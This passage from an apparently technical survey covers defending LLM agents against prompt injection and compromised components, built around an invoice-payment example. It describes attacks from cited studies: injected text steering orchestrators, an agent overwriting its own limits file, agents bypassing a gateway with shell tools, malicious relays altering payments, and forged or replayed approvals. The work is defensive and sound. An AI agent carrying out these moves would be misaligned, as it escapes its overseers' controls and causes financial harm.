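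The designs' guarantees also end at different points. *AgentCap* guarantees that a call reaches a tool only if the policy allows it. That guarantee still holds if a faulty payment tool then turns $1,200 into $12,000. Aljumaily and colleagues judge the action that was carried out, so they have to include the tool's code in their list of trusted components. A component may therefore be missing from a list because the design has made it harmless, or only because the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

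aiAuthZ shows how much can depend on configuration. By default the gateway only returns a verdict, and something else has to carry out the call. If that is the agent's own software, it must respect a refusal, although Kodathala counts that software as untrusted. An optional setting makes the gateway forward permitted calls itself, and the strong version of the claim needs it.

Listing a component as trusted also doesn't show that it works. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four monitors against 33 attack variants that would do harm if they ran. The number that got through was 27 with a list of permitted tools, 18 with a naive check of each call's details, 6 with a hardened version of that check, and 1 with permissions tied to the user's task. A threat model would list any of the four as "the monitor". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that testing found four defects in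 its own implementation that design review had missed.

### Why the policy is always on the list

All five designs require the policy to match its owner's intent, because a gate can check whether a proposal follows the policy but not whether the policy is what the owner intended.

Suppose the invoice company's finance director asks for a rule that payments to new suppliers need approval. An engineer writes one that looks up the supplier's name in the payment history. A forged $4,000 invoice arrives with a familiar name and an unfamiliar account number. The name matches, so the gate allows the payment and the money goes to the attacker. The director meant that payments to new accounts need approval, but no component had the information to detect that the rule checked something else.

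Some errors are easier to find. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules. It warns that the translation carries no guarantee, and proposes checking that every instruction has a matching rule and every rule has an instruction behind it. Those checks should catch a clause the model dropped, but they could miss the error in the supplier rule, because the instruction and the code both use the phrase "new supplier". *AgentCap* includes an analyser that looks for conflicts within a policy. In a customer-service policy, it found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another forbade. An analyser can find that contradiction from the text alone, but it can't detect that a rule is missing if nobody thought to write it.

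Aljumaily and colleagues estimated how much harm missing policy rules cause by deleting rules at random in a simulation where the model always obeyed the attacker. They scored harm from 0 to 10 by the most serious action that ran. Average harm was 0.69 with the full policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, 3.21 at 60%, and 10 with no rules. At 80%, adding human review of actions that followed contact with untrusted text reduced average harm from 1.62 to 0.80. The severity scores and the reviewer's behaviour are assumptions, so the trend matters more than the exact values.

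### When the agent can change the policy

A policy can also give the agent enough access to replace the policy itself. Suppose the company's gate reads its limits from a file in a shared folder. If the policy lets the agent save reports in that folder, the agent could overwrite the file and change its own limits.

1. The agent proposes to overwrite the limits file with one that allows payments of up to $1 million.
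2. The gate sees a permitted write to a permitted folder and allows it.
3. The agent proposes the $12,000 payment.
4. The gate reads the new limit and allows that as well.

If an agent can change the policy, a guarantee that "no action runs against the policy" still holds but gives no protection, because the gate enforces whatever policy is in force at each step. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore excludes policies that the agent can change. Other designs prevent the agent from changing the policy. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* keeps the gate, the rules and the log outside the area where the agent can write. It also stores fingerprints of the gate and the rules there, so that later changes can be detected. aiAuthZ keeps its policy in a database for which the agent has no credentials.

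Indirect changes to the policy are easier to miss. Suppose the company lets the agent pay only the accounts in its supplier records, but also has the agent keep those records up to date. A forged e-mail announces that a supplier has changed banks, the agent updates the record, and the next payment to that supplier passes the check, even though nobody edited the policy file. The company should therefore treat permission to edit any record the gate relies on, including the running total and the list of approvers, as permission to edit the policy.

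### Where to keep the credentials

An agent that can run commands on the machine holding the bank credentials can bypass the gate, and this takes no cleverness on the model's part. Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent products and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. Three remedies are available:

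- **A configuration check** fails if the agent has built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. This is the weakest remedy, since it only reports a problem.
- **A closed network** leaves the gateway as the agent's only way out and gives it no access to the machine's files.
- **A credential broker** keeps the secrets on the gateway. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway fills in the real value only after it has allowed the call.

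The broker is the strongest option because an agent that evades the gateway has no secret to use. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a similar option for web requests, in which the monitor's server can add the credential. But neither arrangement covers authority that doesn't depend on a stored secret. If a browser on the agent's machine is already logged in to the user's bank, the agent can make payments through that browser. For recovery, the AWS and SANS guidance similarly recommends keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

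Kodathala goes further and argues that permission checks inside the agent's own process fail along with that process. This is right for an agent that can run code, but it seems too strong for one that can only read mail and request payments, because a model's text cannot change the program around it unless a tool allows it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* intercepts calls from inside the agent's software but runs its policy engine as a separate service. It gives no guarantee about routes that its interception misses, such as code that opens a raw network connection. This gap matters little for an agent that cannot run code, but it could be most of the risk for a coding agent.

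### How much harm the policy allows

Once the trusted parts work, the attacker's best remaining option is to cause harm using only actions the rules allow, and the company can calculate how much that could cost.

If a policy's only control is a $5,000 limit on each payment, an attacker who wants $100,000 can split it into 20 payments of exactly $5,000, or 21 of about $4,762 to keep each one under the limit. No approver sees any of them, and an agent that makes one payment a minute finishes all 21 in 21 minutes.

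With a cumulative limit of C dollars a day, the loss over d days is at most C × d. The company's limit is $10,000 a day, so the same theft takes at least ten days. The total loss now depends on how soon someone notices. If the company checks its bank statement every morning, it can probably keep the loss to one or two days' worth. If it waits for a monthly review after 21 working days, it could lose $210,000.

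The daily limit depends on how its counter works. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $10,000 just before and another $10,000 just after. Two gates with separate counters would allow $20,000 a day between them. If one gate checks two payments at the same moment, both may pass because each is checked against the old total.

The published designs don't have this limit built in. The sample banking policy in *AgentCap* issues a permission that expires after 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent can't reuse it but can ask for another. aiAuthZ limits the number of calls to each tool in a fixed period, but doesn't directly limit the amount of money. The policy language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* has no built-in notion of time, so a policy writer who wants a daily limit has to track timestamps by hand.

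A crude measure can understate the harm an agent does through actions its policy allows. The 0.69 out of 10 that Aljumaily and colleagues report for their strongest monitor comes from three of thirteen tasks, each with a severity of 3. They rate severity by the tool used, not by what the agent does with it, so a false report scores 3 however serious the falsehood. They acknowledge this and suggest that an operator with more at stake should send such actions to a person sooner. In their simulation, human review after contact with untrusted text cut the score from 0.69 to 0.26, with 0.57 reviews per ordinary task. The invoice agent reads untrusted text every time it opens an invoice, so for this company the same rule would send every payment to finance.

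### Measured protection and its cost

These gates add very little delay. A check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds in *AgentCap* and at most 0.03 milliseconds in aiAuthZ, while a model call takes seconds. The main drawback is that the gates block some legitimate work.

*AgentCap* measured both sides on two public test suites. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, and 949 versions of them with planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to cause direct harm or steal data. The policies were fixed before the tests began.

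| Suite and model | Attack success, without and with *AgentCap* | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fall in tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% | 5.9 points |

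The protection is substantial, though each figure comes from a single run. The policies still had gaps, despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o worked behind the same policies, and some attacks on it succeeded. Some of these attacks set a value that no rule protected. The sample banking policy, for example, protects the recipient of a transfer but not the amount. Others supplied a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A third group only needed the agent to write something in its reply, which a gate on tool calls doesn't cover.

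How much legitimate work a gate blocks depends heavily on its policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested two policies with the same monitor on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the agent and repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results. The stricter policy refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.6% under the strict policy and to 0.9% under the other. With no attack under way, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks with neither policy, 33.2% under the strict one and 62.5% under the other. Changing only the rules therefore kept almost all the protection and more than halved the loss of completed tasks, but the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did with neither policy.

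*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested commands and file operations instead of planted text. The table gives results for 117 attempts to get around the rules and 54 legitimate tasks.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design with gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
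| The same, plus a check that the approved file is the one that runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

As with the models earlier, these figures treat every request for human approval as granted. The file check made no difference to these attacks because it addresses attacks in which the agent swaps a file after approval. It raised the share of those attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

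The sandbox produced the largest gain over the gate, so anyone who quotes the 7.7% figure has to count the sandbox as a trusted part. That figure rests partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. When 66 of the attacks were run against the real sandbox, 5 took effect, a similar overall rate, although the two methods often disagreed on individual cases. In one of the five, the agent deleted a file on a different disk and the sandbox raised no error. The refusals also came from the sandbox. It blocked work in a temporary folder that the gate allowed, so some of the 11.1% came from a mismatch between the two sets of rules and was not necessary for security.

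A small test of aiAuthZ on AgentDojo's banking tasks shows the drawback most relevant to the invoice company. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made under attack, although neither model completed an attack without the gateway either. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut completed tasks from 100% to 80%. The company could send first payments to finance instead of refusing them, but then it would again rely on its approvers to catch the forged invoice.

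## What a compromised orchestrator can do

If the invoice company sends every first payment to finance for approval, some component has to carry the request to the approvers and return their consents to the gate, and in many designs this is the orchestrator. The orchestrator also hands invoices to the agent, passes the agent's proposals to the gate and reports the outcome to the user. If compromised, it can falsify what it passes on at each step.

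### Steered and owned orchestrators

Papers use "compromised" for two situations. In the first, an attacker has steered the orchestrator's model with injected text, but the software around the model still runs as written. In the second, the attacker owns the orchestrator, meaning they control its code, the machine it runs on or the network path its messages take. If the orchestrator contains no model, only the second is possible.

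An attacker who controls the orchestrator can tell each party something different, use any key stored on the machine and rewrite the orchestrator's records. A steered model can only produce text and tool calls. It can write that finance approved the $12,000, but it can't produce an approver's cryptographic signature or delete a line from a log unless some tool lets it. A new session may end the steering if the attacker's text hasn't reached the agent's memory, but neither a new session nor a better model helps against a compromised orchestrator.

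Treating an owned orchestrator and a steered one as the same case leads to mistakes. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that nobody can trust a compromised agent's own activity records, because the code that misbehaves also writes them, and it includes prompt injection among the causes of compromise. This is right for an owned agent, but when injected text has only steered the model, ordinary code usually writes the log, which will correctly show the model's request for $12,000. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes a compromised orchestrator from its threat model, yet one of its experiments plants a line in the text its orchestrator reads, so the exclusion is evidently meant to cover only an owned orchestrator.

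### How injected text spreads between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested the steered case, in which the attacker controls content that at least one agent processes but not the agents themselves. Their test system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 50 injections on each of 14 attack routes. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

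| Route of the attack | Instructions in prompts only | With signed messages | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Through the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

The other three defences were filters at each agent's boundary, tool permissions fixed by role, and a monitor that flagged unusual message patterns. Attacks through the orchestrator made it send work to the wrong agent, corrupted the result it assembled from the other agents' work, or kept it from stopping a compromised job. Paul and Nandy consider these attacks the most damaging when they succeed, because they turn one agent's failure into a failure of the whole system.

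These rates probably overstate the risk with current models. The paper tested every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest rate of the three. But it used a fixed set of injections, and an attacker who adapts to the defences could do better. The paper also gives a combined rate of 4.2% for all routes, but the rates in the last column average 3.2% when weighted by the number of injections.

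The drop from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. A signature stops text that falsely claims to come from another agent, but it shouldn't stop a steered agent from sending a poisoned message, because that agent's own software would sign it. Paul and Nandy nevertheless list this attack among those that signing prevents. Their signed messages also recorded where the content came from, which may have helped, but they didn't test the signature and the record separately.

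An attacker can also steer an orchestrator by changing how other agents appear to it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested orchestrators with four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. In some tasks, a subagent's label named the wrong model. Swapping the model-family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer. When another subagent contradicted that answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky subagent's answer 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent software. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol in one of its two setups and 100% for Kimi-K2.6.

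Contradictions of this kind were uncommon in the 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the results, and experts agreed reasonably well with its judgments on a sample of 96. Still, the study weakens the case for using a second agent to check the first. If the invoice company adds an agent that looks for fraud, the orchestrator may pay an invoice even after receiving that agent's warning.

### Relay services between the model and the agent

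Many agents reach their model through a relay, also called a router, a service that offers models from several providers at one address. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes, the agent's software sends its request with a key that the relay issued. The relay picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and passes back the answer. Encryption protects each connection but ends at the relay, so the relay can read the full text of every prompt, tool call and tool result.

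The relay's operator controls a point on the network path without having to break into anything. If the model proposes to pay a genuine supplier $3,000, the relay can replace the account number before the call reaches the company, and the company's software cannot detect the change. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that the answer a customer receives is the one the provider's model gave.

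Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two relays used triggers to evade detection, 17 used cloud credentials the researchers planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers exposed.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 responses to harmless requests for code and setup instructions. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These relays might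 have added hidden instructions or merely inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which.

The two studies are consistent. If 2% of relays inserted malicious code, as in the first study, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The samples also differ a lot, since Wu and colleagues required public prices, an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which probably screened out some of the worst operators. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests with no credentials to steal, so a relay that attacks only during long sessions or when a password is present would have passed.

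A relay with an honest operator can also be compromised. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package for running relays, in March 2026. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Relays may also buy access from one another, forming a chain. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys to see what an attacker could gain from such a chain. Strangers routed two billion tokens of traffic through the decoys, which exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running without asking a person before it acted.

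The damage a hostile relay can do depends on which side of the gate it is on. A relay between the model and the company's software can alter only proposals, and the gate is already designed on the assumption that proposals may be malicious. For payments, this relay is no worse than a hostile model, although it can also read everything it relays. A relay between the gate and the payment tool is much more dangerous because it can change a $1,200 payment to $12,000 after the gate has checked it, so the company should have its executor connect directly to the bank.

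*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the relay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it is running. If the hardware and the code are sound, the operator can no longer read or edit the traffic, but users must then trust the hardware maker as well.

### What the orchestrator could do with an invoice

| Power | At the invoice company | What removes or limits it |
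|---|---|---|
| Change arguments | Puts the attacker's account number into a $3,000 payment | The gate limits the loss to what the policy allows |
| Drop warnings | Deletes the agent's note that the supplier's bank details are new | A separate route for warnings to finance |
| Claim an approval | Reports that two people consented to $12,000 | Signatures from keys that only the approvers hold |
| Replay an approval | Submits last month's consent again | Approvals that expire and work only once |
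| Misreport the result | Tells the user that the genuine supplier has been paid | A receipt from the bank |
| Delay or refuse | Never passes on an invoice | Nothing, though somebody may notice |

A steered orchestrator can attempt everything in the table, but it can fake an approval only by writing text, such as repeating an old consent if it has the wording. An owned orchestrator can also copy the old consent byte for byte from storage, sign with any keys it finds, and answer the user's questions with invented results.

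A compromised orchestrator can suppress warnings. If the agent's software signs its note about the new bank details, the orchestrator can't edit the note without detection, but it can discard the whole message. Finance would notice the loss only if it expected a message. It is safer for the gate to require a signed result from the fraud check, positive or negative, before it sends any payment to the approvers, so that a missing result stops the payment.

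### Forgers with and without the signing key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when a component forges an approval. In their system, a supervisor made of ordinary code passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that reviewed it, then to an executor that could change a database of e-mail records. Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything, which forged the same message that a compromised orchestrator would.

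The executor could apply two checks. The first required a signed token, valid for one task and one use. The second ran in separate code and tested the proposed action, and the data it touched, against the policy rules, without using the validator's output. There were 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The forger held the signing key.

Every unsafe task ran with neither check in place, and also with the token alone, because the forger could sign a valid token for anything. The policy check alone blocked every unsafe task, and adding the token changed nothing. This comparison comes from a single run of the 60 tasks. This result also depends on having a correct policy. In the main tests, the policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. A second policy, written without using the labels, also blocked every unsafe task.

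They didn't test a forger without the key. Such a forger should fail at the token check, because nobody can compute a valid signature without the key, and a one-use token can't be reused. This is well-understood cryptography, so the missing experiment isn't a serious gap. Whether the forger has the key roughly separates the two kinds of compromise at the invoice company. A steered orchestrator doesn't have it, provided that the key never appears in a prompt and no tool will sign on the orchestrator's behalf, while an owned orchestrator has every key on its machine.

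Signatures are still necessary alongside the policy check. The gate can work out for itself whether $3,000 is within the limits, but it can't determine from the policy whether two members of the finance staff have consented to $12,000. It needs signatures that only those two people could have produced, made with keys on devices that the orchestrator can't reach. The gate should therefore work out whatever it can for itself and accept signatures only for the rest.

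Safin and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, placing a fabricated approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. No unsafe task ran, even with both checks off, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But it also rejected 49% of the legitimate tasks in one set of trials and 59% in the other. When an extra model removed the fabricated approvals first, the figure fell to 7%. The fake approval was blatant, and a subtler one might have passed the validator. An attacker could still stop a supplier from being paid by attaching an obvious forgery to the supplier's invoice.

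### Why a signature can come too late

A signature shows that a message hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a compromised orchestrator writes the message, the attacker may have influenced its content before it was signed.

Chen and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks such as granting access, approving spending and setting up vendors. An orchestrator read the user's request and turned each requirement into an exact quotation plus a rule that code could check. Ordinary code signed the resulting list, and other agents proposed a decision. Code then checked the signature and the decision, and blocked the action if either check failed. The table gives the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

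| Model | No attack | List changed after signing | Line injected before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

Without signatures, the same change in transit led to violations in 50% to 92% of runs, so signing works for its purpose. But it works by stopping the job, and none of the tampered signed runs completed the user's task. An attacker on the network path can still block work.

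For the attacks in the last column, the attacker only had to add one line to the request, either saying that the user had withdrawn or changed a requirement or telling the orchestrator to leave it out. The code checked that every quotation appeared in the request, but the request by then included the attacker's line, so a quotation from that line passed. Every violation in that column came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it.

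At the invoice company, the user might ask the system to pay whatever is due, but only to accounts that finance has checked. A forged invoice includes a false statement that the user no longer requires checked accounts. The orchestrator leaves the rule out of its instructions to the agent, its software signs the instructions, and the agent finds the signature valid. The gate could still enforce the rule if the company had written it into the policy, but not if the rule existed only in the user's request.

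These models are small, and larger ones may better resist a single planted line. Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed set of checks before signing, including a search for requirements missing from the list. The checks stopped every violation from the injected lines, but they also rejected 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. They were built partly from the wording of the attacks they had to catch. A more robust defense is to keep the user's own words separate from forwarded text and show the user the list of requirements before anything signs it.

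### Delegation tokens

An orchestrator often has to pass some of its authority to another agent. It can do this with a delegation token, a signed record of what the recipient may do. In the strict form, each holder can pass on only the same permissions or fewer. Suppose finance gives the orchestrator a token to pay checked accounts up to $5,000 until six o'clock, and the orchestrator gives the invoice agent a token for one supplier and $3,000. When the invoice agent calls the payment tool, the tool checks each token back to finance and refuses the call if any token grants more than the one before it. A compromised orchestrator therefore can't give an agent permissions that the orchestrator never had. The signed permissions in *AgentCap* are strict delegation tokens.

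Other tokens record authority without enforcing it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that records who gave the authority, its scope, the session it belongs to and each agent that passed it on. The first signature covers the scope, so nobody can widen it unnoticed. But the design relies on the application to check that an action falls within that scope. If the payment tool never checks, the token can only help an investigator afterwards.

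The token's session number and expiry time prevent replay in another session. The token stays valid within the same session, for 24 hours by default, so preventing a second payment on the same authority requires a record of what has already been used. Dalugoda also acknowledges that a steered agent can add a genuine entry with a misleading description of what it is doing.

The first version of HDP uses the token issuer's key for every signature, including those for later steps in the chain. This weakness matters more here. If the orchestrator holds that key to record its own step, an attacker who controls the orchestrator can also forge the original grant. Dalugoda excludes attackers who have the issuer's key and plans separate keys for a later version. Until then, the key has to stay on a machine where the orchestrator can request signatures but can't read the key. That machine must check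 what it signs.

### Receipts signed by the service

None of these measures stops an orchestrator from telling the user that a payment went to the right supplier. Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the systems it runs on and its network path, and proposes that the service at the far end should write the record. For a payment it would work like this:

1. The bank receives the call with a signed authorization token, which contains the company's public encryption key.
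2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and a fingerprint of the request and of the response. It encrypts the receipt for the company and signs it.
4. The bank adds the receipt to a public log that allows additions but no undetected changes.
5. The company finds the receipts for its token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

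The orchestrator has neither the bank's signing key nor the company's decryption key, so it can't forge or alter a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying it takes about 0.28, excluding network delays.

The standard receipt contains only fingerprints of the request and response, so it doesn't show the amount or the payee unless the bank adds them. The company needs its own copy of the payment that the gate allowed, so that it can compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one on the receipt. A mismatch shows that something changed between the gate and the bank. The money has gone by then, so a compromised orchestrator can still make a bad payment, though it can't hide the payment for long.

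A log can return ten genuine receipts and leave out ten others, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. The biggest practical obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The invoice company's bank statement is already a good substitute, as long as finance gets it directly from the bank and not through the orchestrator. Signed receipts would add the most for services that keep no statement for their customers.

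### What the orchestrator can still do

Even with all of these measures in place, the orchestrator keeps four powers.

A compromised orchestrator can fail to forward an invoice, a warning or a question from finance. Checking signatures won't reveal a message that never arrived, and a service can't issue a receipt for a call it never received. The company can detect the omission only through a source outside the orchestrator, such as a count of the invoices in the mailbox or a complaint from an unpaid supplier.

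**Delay.** A compromised orchestrator can do more harm by holding a genuine approval for a week than by losing it. For example, finance may approve a payment on Monday and learn on Wednesday that the supplier's account was compromised. An expiry time on the approval limits the damage, as does checking at the moment of payment that the consent still stands, but neither ensures that an urgent invoice is paid on time.

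**Leaking.** An orchestrator that reads invoices can disclose account numbers, prices and supplier names. One steered by injected text can leak only through its tools and replies, and the company can put the tools behind the gate. An attacker who owns the orchestrator can copy everything over any open network connection. A relay needs no extra connection, since it can store each conversation while returning correct answers. Wu and colleagues point out that tests of those answers can't reveal the storage. The reliable protection is to give the orchestrator less to read, and above all no passwords or keys.

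**Choosing among allowed actions.** A compromised orchestrator can choose which permitted payments to propose and in what order, even though the gate controls whether each one may go ahead. It can pay a favoured supplier early, let another go unpaid, or use up the daily allowance on forged invoices. It can also choose when to ask finance for consent and, in many designs, how to describe the payment to them.

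## Making an approval cover exactly the action that runs

An orchestrator that describes payments to finance staff can describe them falsely. For the forged $12,000 invoice, it might write that the money is for the usual packaging supplier and that the bank details have not changed. Two staff members who believe this have good reason to approve the payment. If they do, the gate counts two genuine approvals for a payment that neither meant to allow.

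### Deceived, careless and compromised approvers

A deceived approver reads the request and judges it sensibly, but the request is inaccurate. A careless approver gets an accurate request and approves it without reading it closely. A compromised approver works for the attacker or has lost control of the device that signs approvals.

Accurate information helps an approver who is being deceived, and fewer requests may help one who is careless. Neither helps when the approver is compromised, because a compromised approver will consent to a theft even when it is described accurately. Guarding against that requires more approvers.

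An attacker can also deceive finance through the invoice itself. Suppose the request correctly shows $12,000 going to a particular account, but the account belongs to the attacker. No display built from the payment alone can reveal this, so finance has to compare the account with its own records, or phone the supplier on a number it had before the invoice arrived.

### The conditions an approval must meet

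*Approve What, Exactly?*, by Kodathala and two co-authors, compares approving an agent's action to two-factor login. A one-time code doesn't protect a user who types both the password and the code into a fake login page, because the attacker then has both. Similarly, an approval doesn't protect against a compromised agent if the agent can produce the approval itself.

| Condition | What could happen at the invoice company without it |
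|---|---|
| The agent cannot produce the approval | The agent answers "yes" to its own question in the chat |
| The approval names the exact action | Consent to $1,200 releases $12,000 |
| The approval works once | The company pays one bill twice on one consent |
| Trusted code writes what the approver reads | Finance reads that the bank details haven't changed |
| Others can verify the approval | Nobody can prove to an auditor who consented to what |
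| Requests are limited in number | The agent keeps asking until somebody says yes |

The paper adds that a standing approval, such as "allow similar payments", may cover only actions that match everything the approver saw, except for details the approver explicitly left open within a limit.

The second condition in the table is approval binding, and payment law had a version of it before agents existed. European rules from 2018 require the code a payer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

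Amount and payee cover most of what matters in a bank transfer, as long as "payee" means the account and not just a name. They cover much less of what an agent does, since an e-mail, for example, can do harm through its text or an extra recipient. In one simulation, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when the approver saw the whole action. The software bound the approval to every detail in both cases, so the difference came from what the approver could see.

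### From a proposal to a signed approval

The paper's own design is a gateway called ASU, for Agent Step-Up. It does the work of both the policy gate and the executor, on a machine that the agent cannot reach. A $12,000 payment would go through it like this:

1. The agent sends its proposal, with a free-text explanation if it has one.
2. The gateway rewrites the proposal in a standard form, Δ. This lists the tool, its arguments (here the amount and the account), who is asking, and when the request expires. The explanation isn't part of it.
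3. The gateway computes h = H(Δ). H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing anything in Δ changes h, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second action with the same h.
4. The policy requires approval, so the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The approver opens a page on their own phone. It shows a description that the gateway's code has built from Δ.
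6. If the approver consents, the phone signs a message made from h, the reference number and a random value that the gateway uses only once.
7. The gateway verifies the signature. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ.

For the invoice company, two of the three finance staff would each have to sign the same h on their own phones before the last step.

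One payment can be written in many ways, for example with its fields in a different order, and without a standard form each version would have a different hash. The form must also keep different payments distinct. ASU rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't list, and it allows only one amount and one currency per call, so an agent can't add a second amount that the checks overlook.

Running the stored copy prevents the agent from changing the payment after finance has approved it. If the agent sends the details again and their hash differs from h, the gateway rejects the request.

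The signature proves which hash the phone signed but not what was on the screen, because the signing hardware doesn't display the message it signs. The approver therefore has to trust the gateway's page. The paper's formal proof assumes that this page is honest and that the approver bases the decision on the trusted part of it. The company would have to add the gateway's machine and the approvers' phones to its list of trusted components.

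The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to return a request for approval, not counting network delays, so nearly all the waiting is for the approver.

### What current software binds

Most agent software lacks some of these protections by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software libraries that developers use to run agents. Some runtimes have more than one approval feature, and the team could measure binding (whether the action that runs is the one the user approved) in eight features. Three passed, one passed unless somebody could write to the stored session, and the other four let somebody change the action after the approval.

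In five features, an approval worked only once in normal operation, but restoring an earlier saved state made the action run again. None of the seven features tested for repeated requests limited them, and in five runtimes a single model turn produced 20 pending requests. A review of the code found no runtime that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

These results describe defaults, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and an approval design from Microsoft already bind approvals well to the actions they cover.

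These failures have also occurred in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the product ran, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the run. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to an approved script. Several other papers from 2026 focus mainly on defeating approval steps and report the same classes of failure.

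### What a trusted display adds

Binding does not help if the approver consents to the wrong action. Preventing that requires a trusted display, which is a description that trusted code generates from the action, not from the agent's account of it. Xiaoqi Weng coined the term "consent integrity" for the property that what a person approves is what executes. According to *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026), Weng defined the property for coding agents but assumed a trusted display instead of building one.

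Irshad and colleagues built an approval system for agents that use a web browser. The owner of a web page writes its button labels, which may not match what the buttons do, so the software reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit. It also checks whether those values came from the user's instruction or from the page. It shows the result in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot alter, and checks the action again just before sending it.

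The test had 24 scenarios and five models. With the card, no attack succeeded against any model, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks without any false blocks. Without the card, the attack success rate was 68% to 100% according to the paper's abstract and 80% to 100% according to its introduction. However, the test used a simulated confirmer and let the attacker control only web content. An attacker who controlled the agent's machine could presumably change the card too.

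*Approve What, Exactly?* compares the two kinds of description, using 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. The role is realistic because some products already send approvals to a model. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, first from the agent's description and then from the trusted display.

In one case, the user asked the agent to e-mail a report to the boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the e-mail when shown the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but all 15 refused when shown the trusted display, which listed both recipients.

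| | Agent's description | Trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Attacks refused, range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

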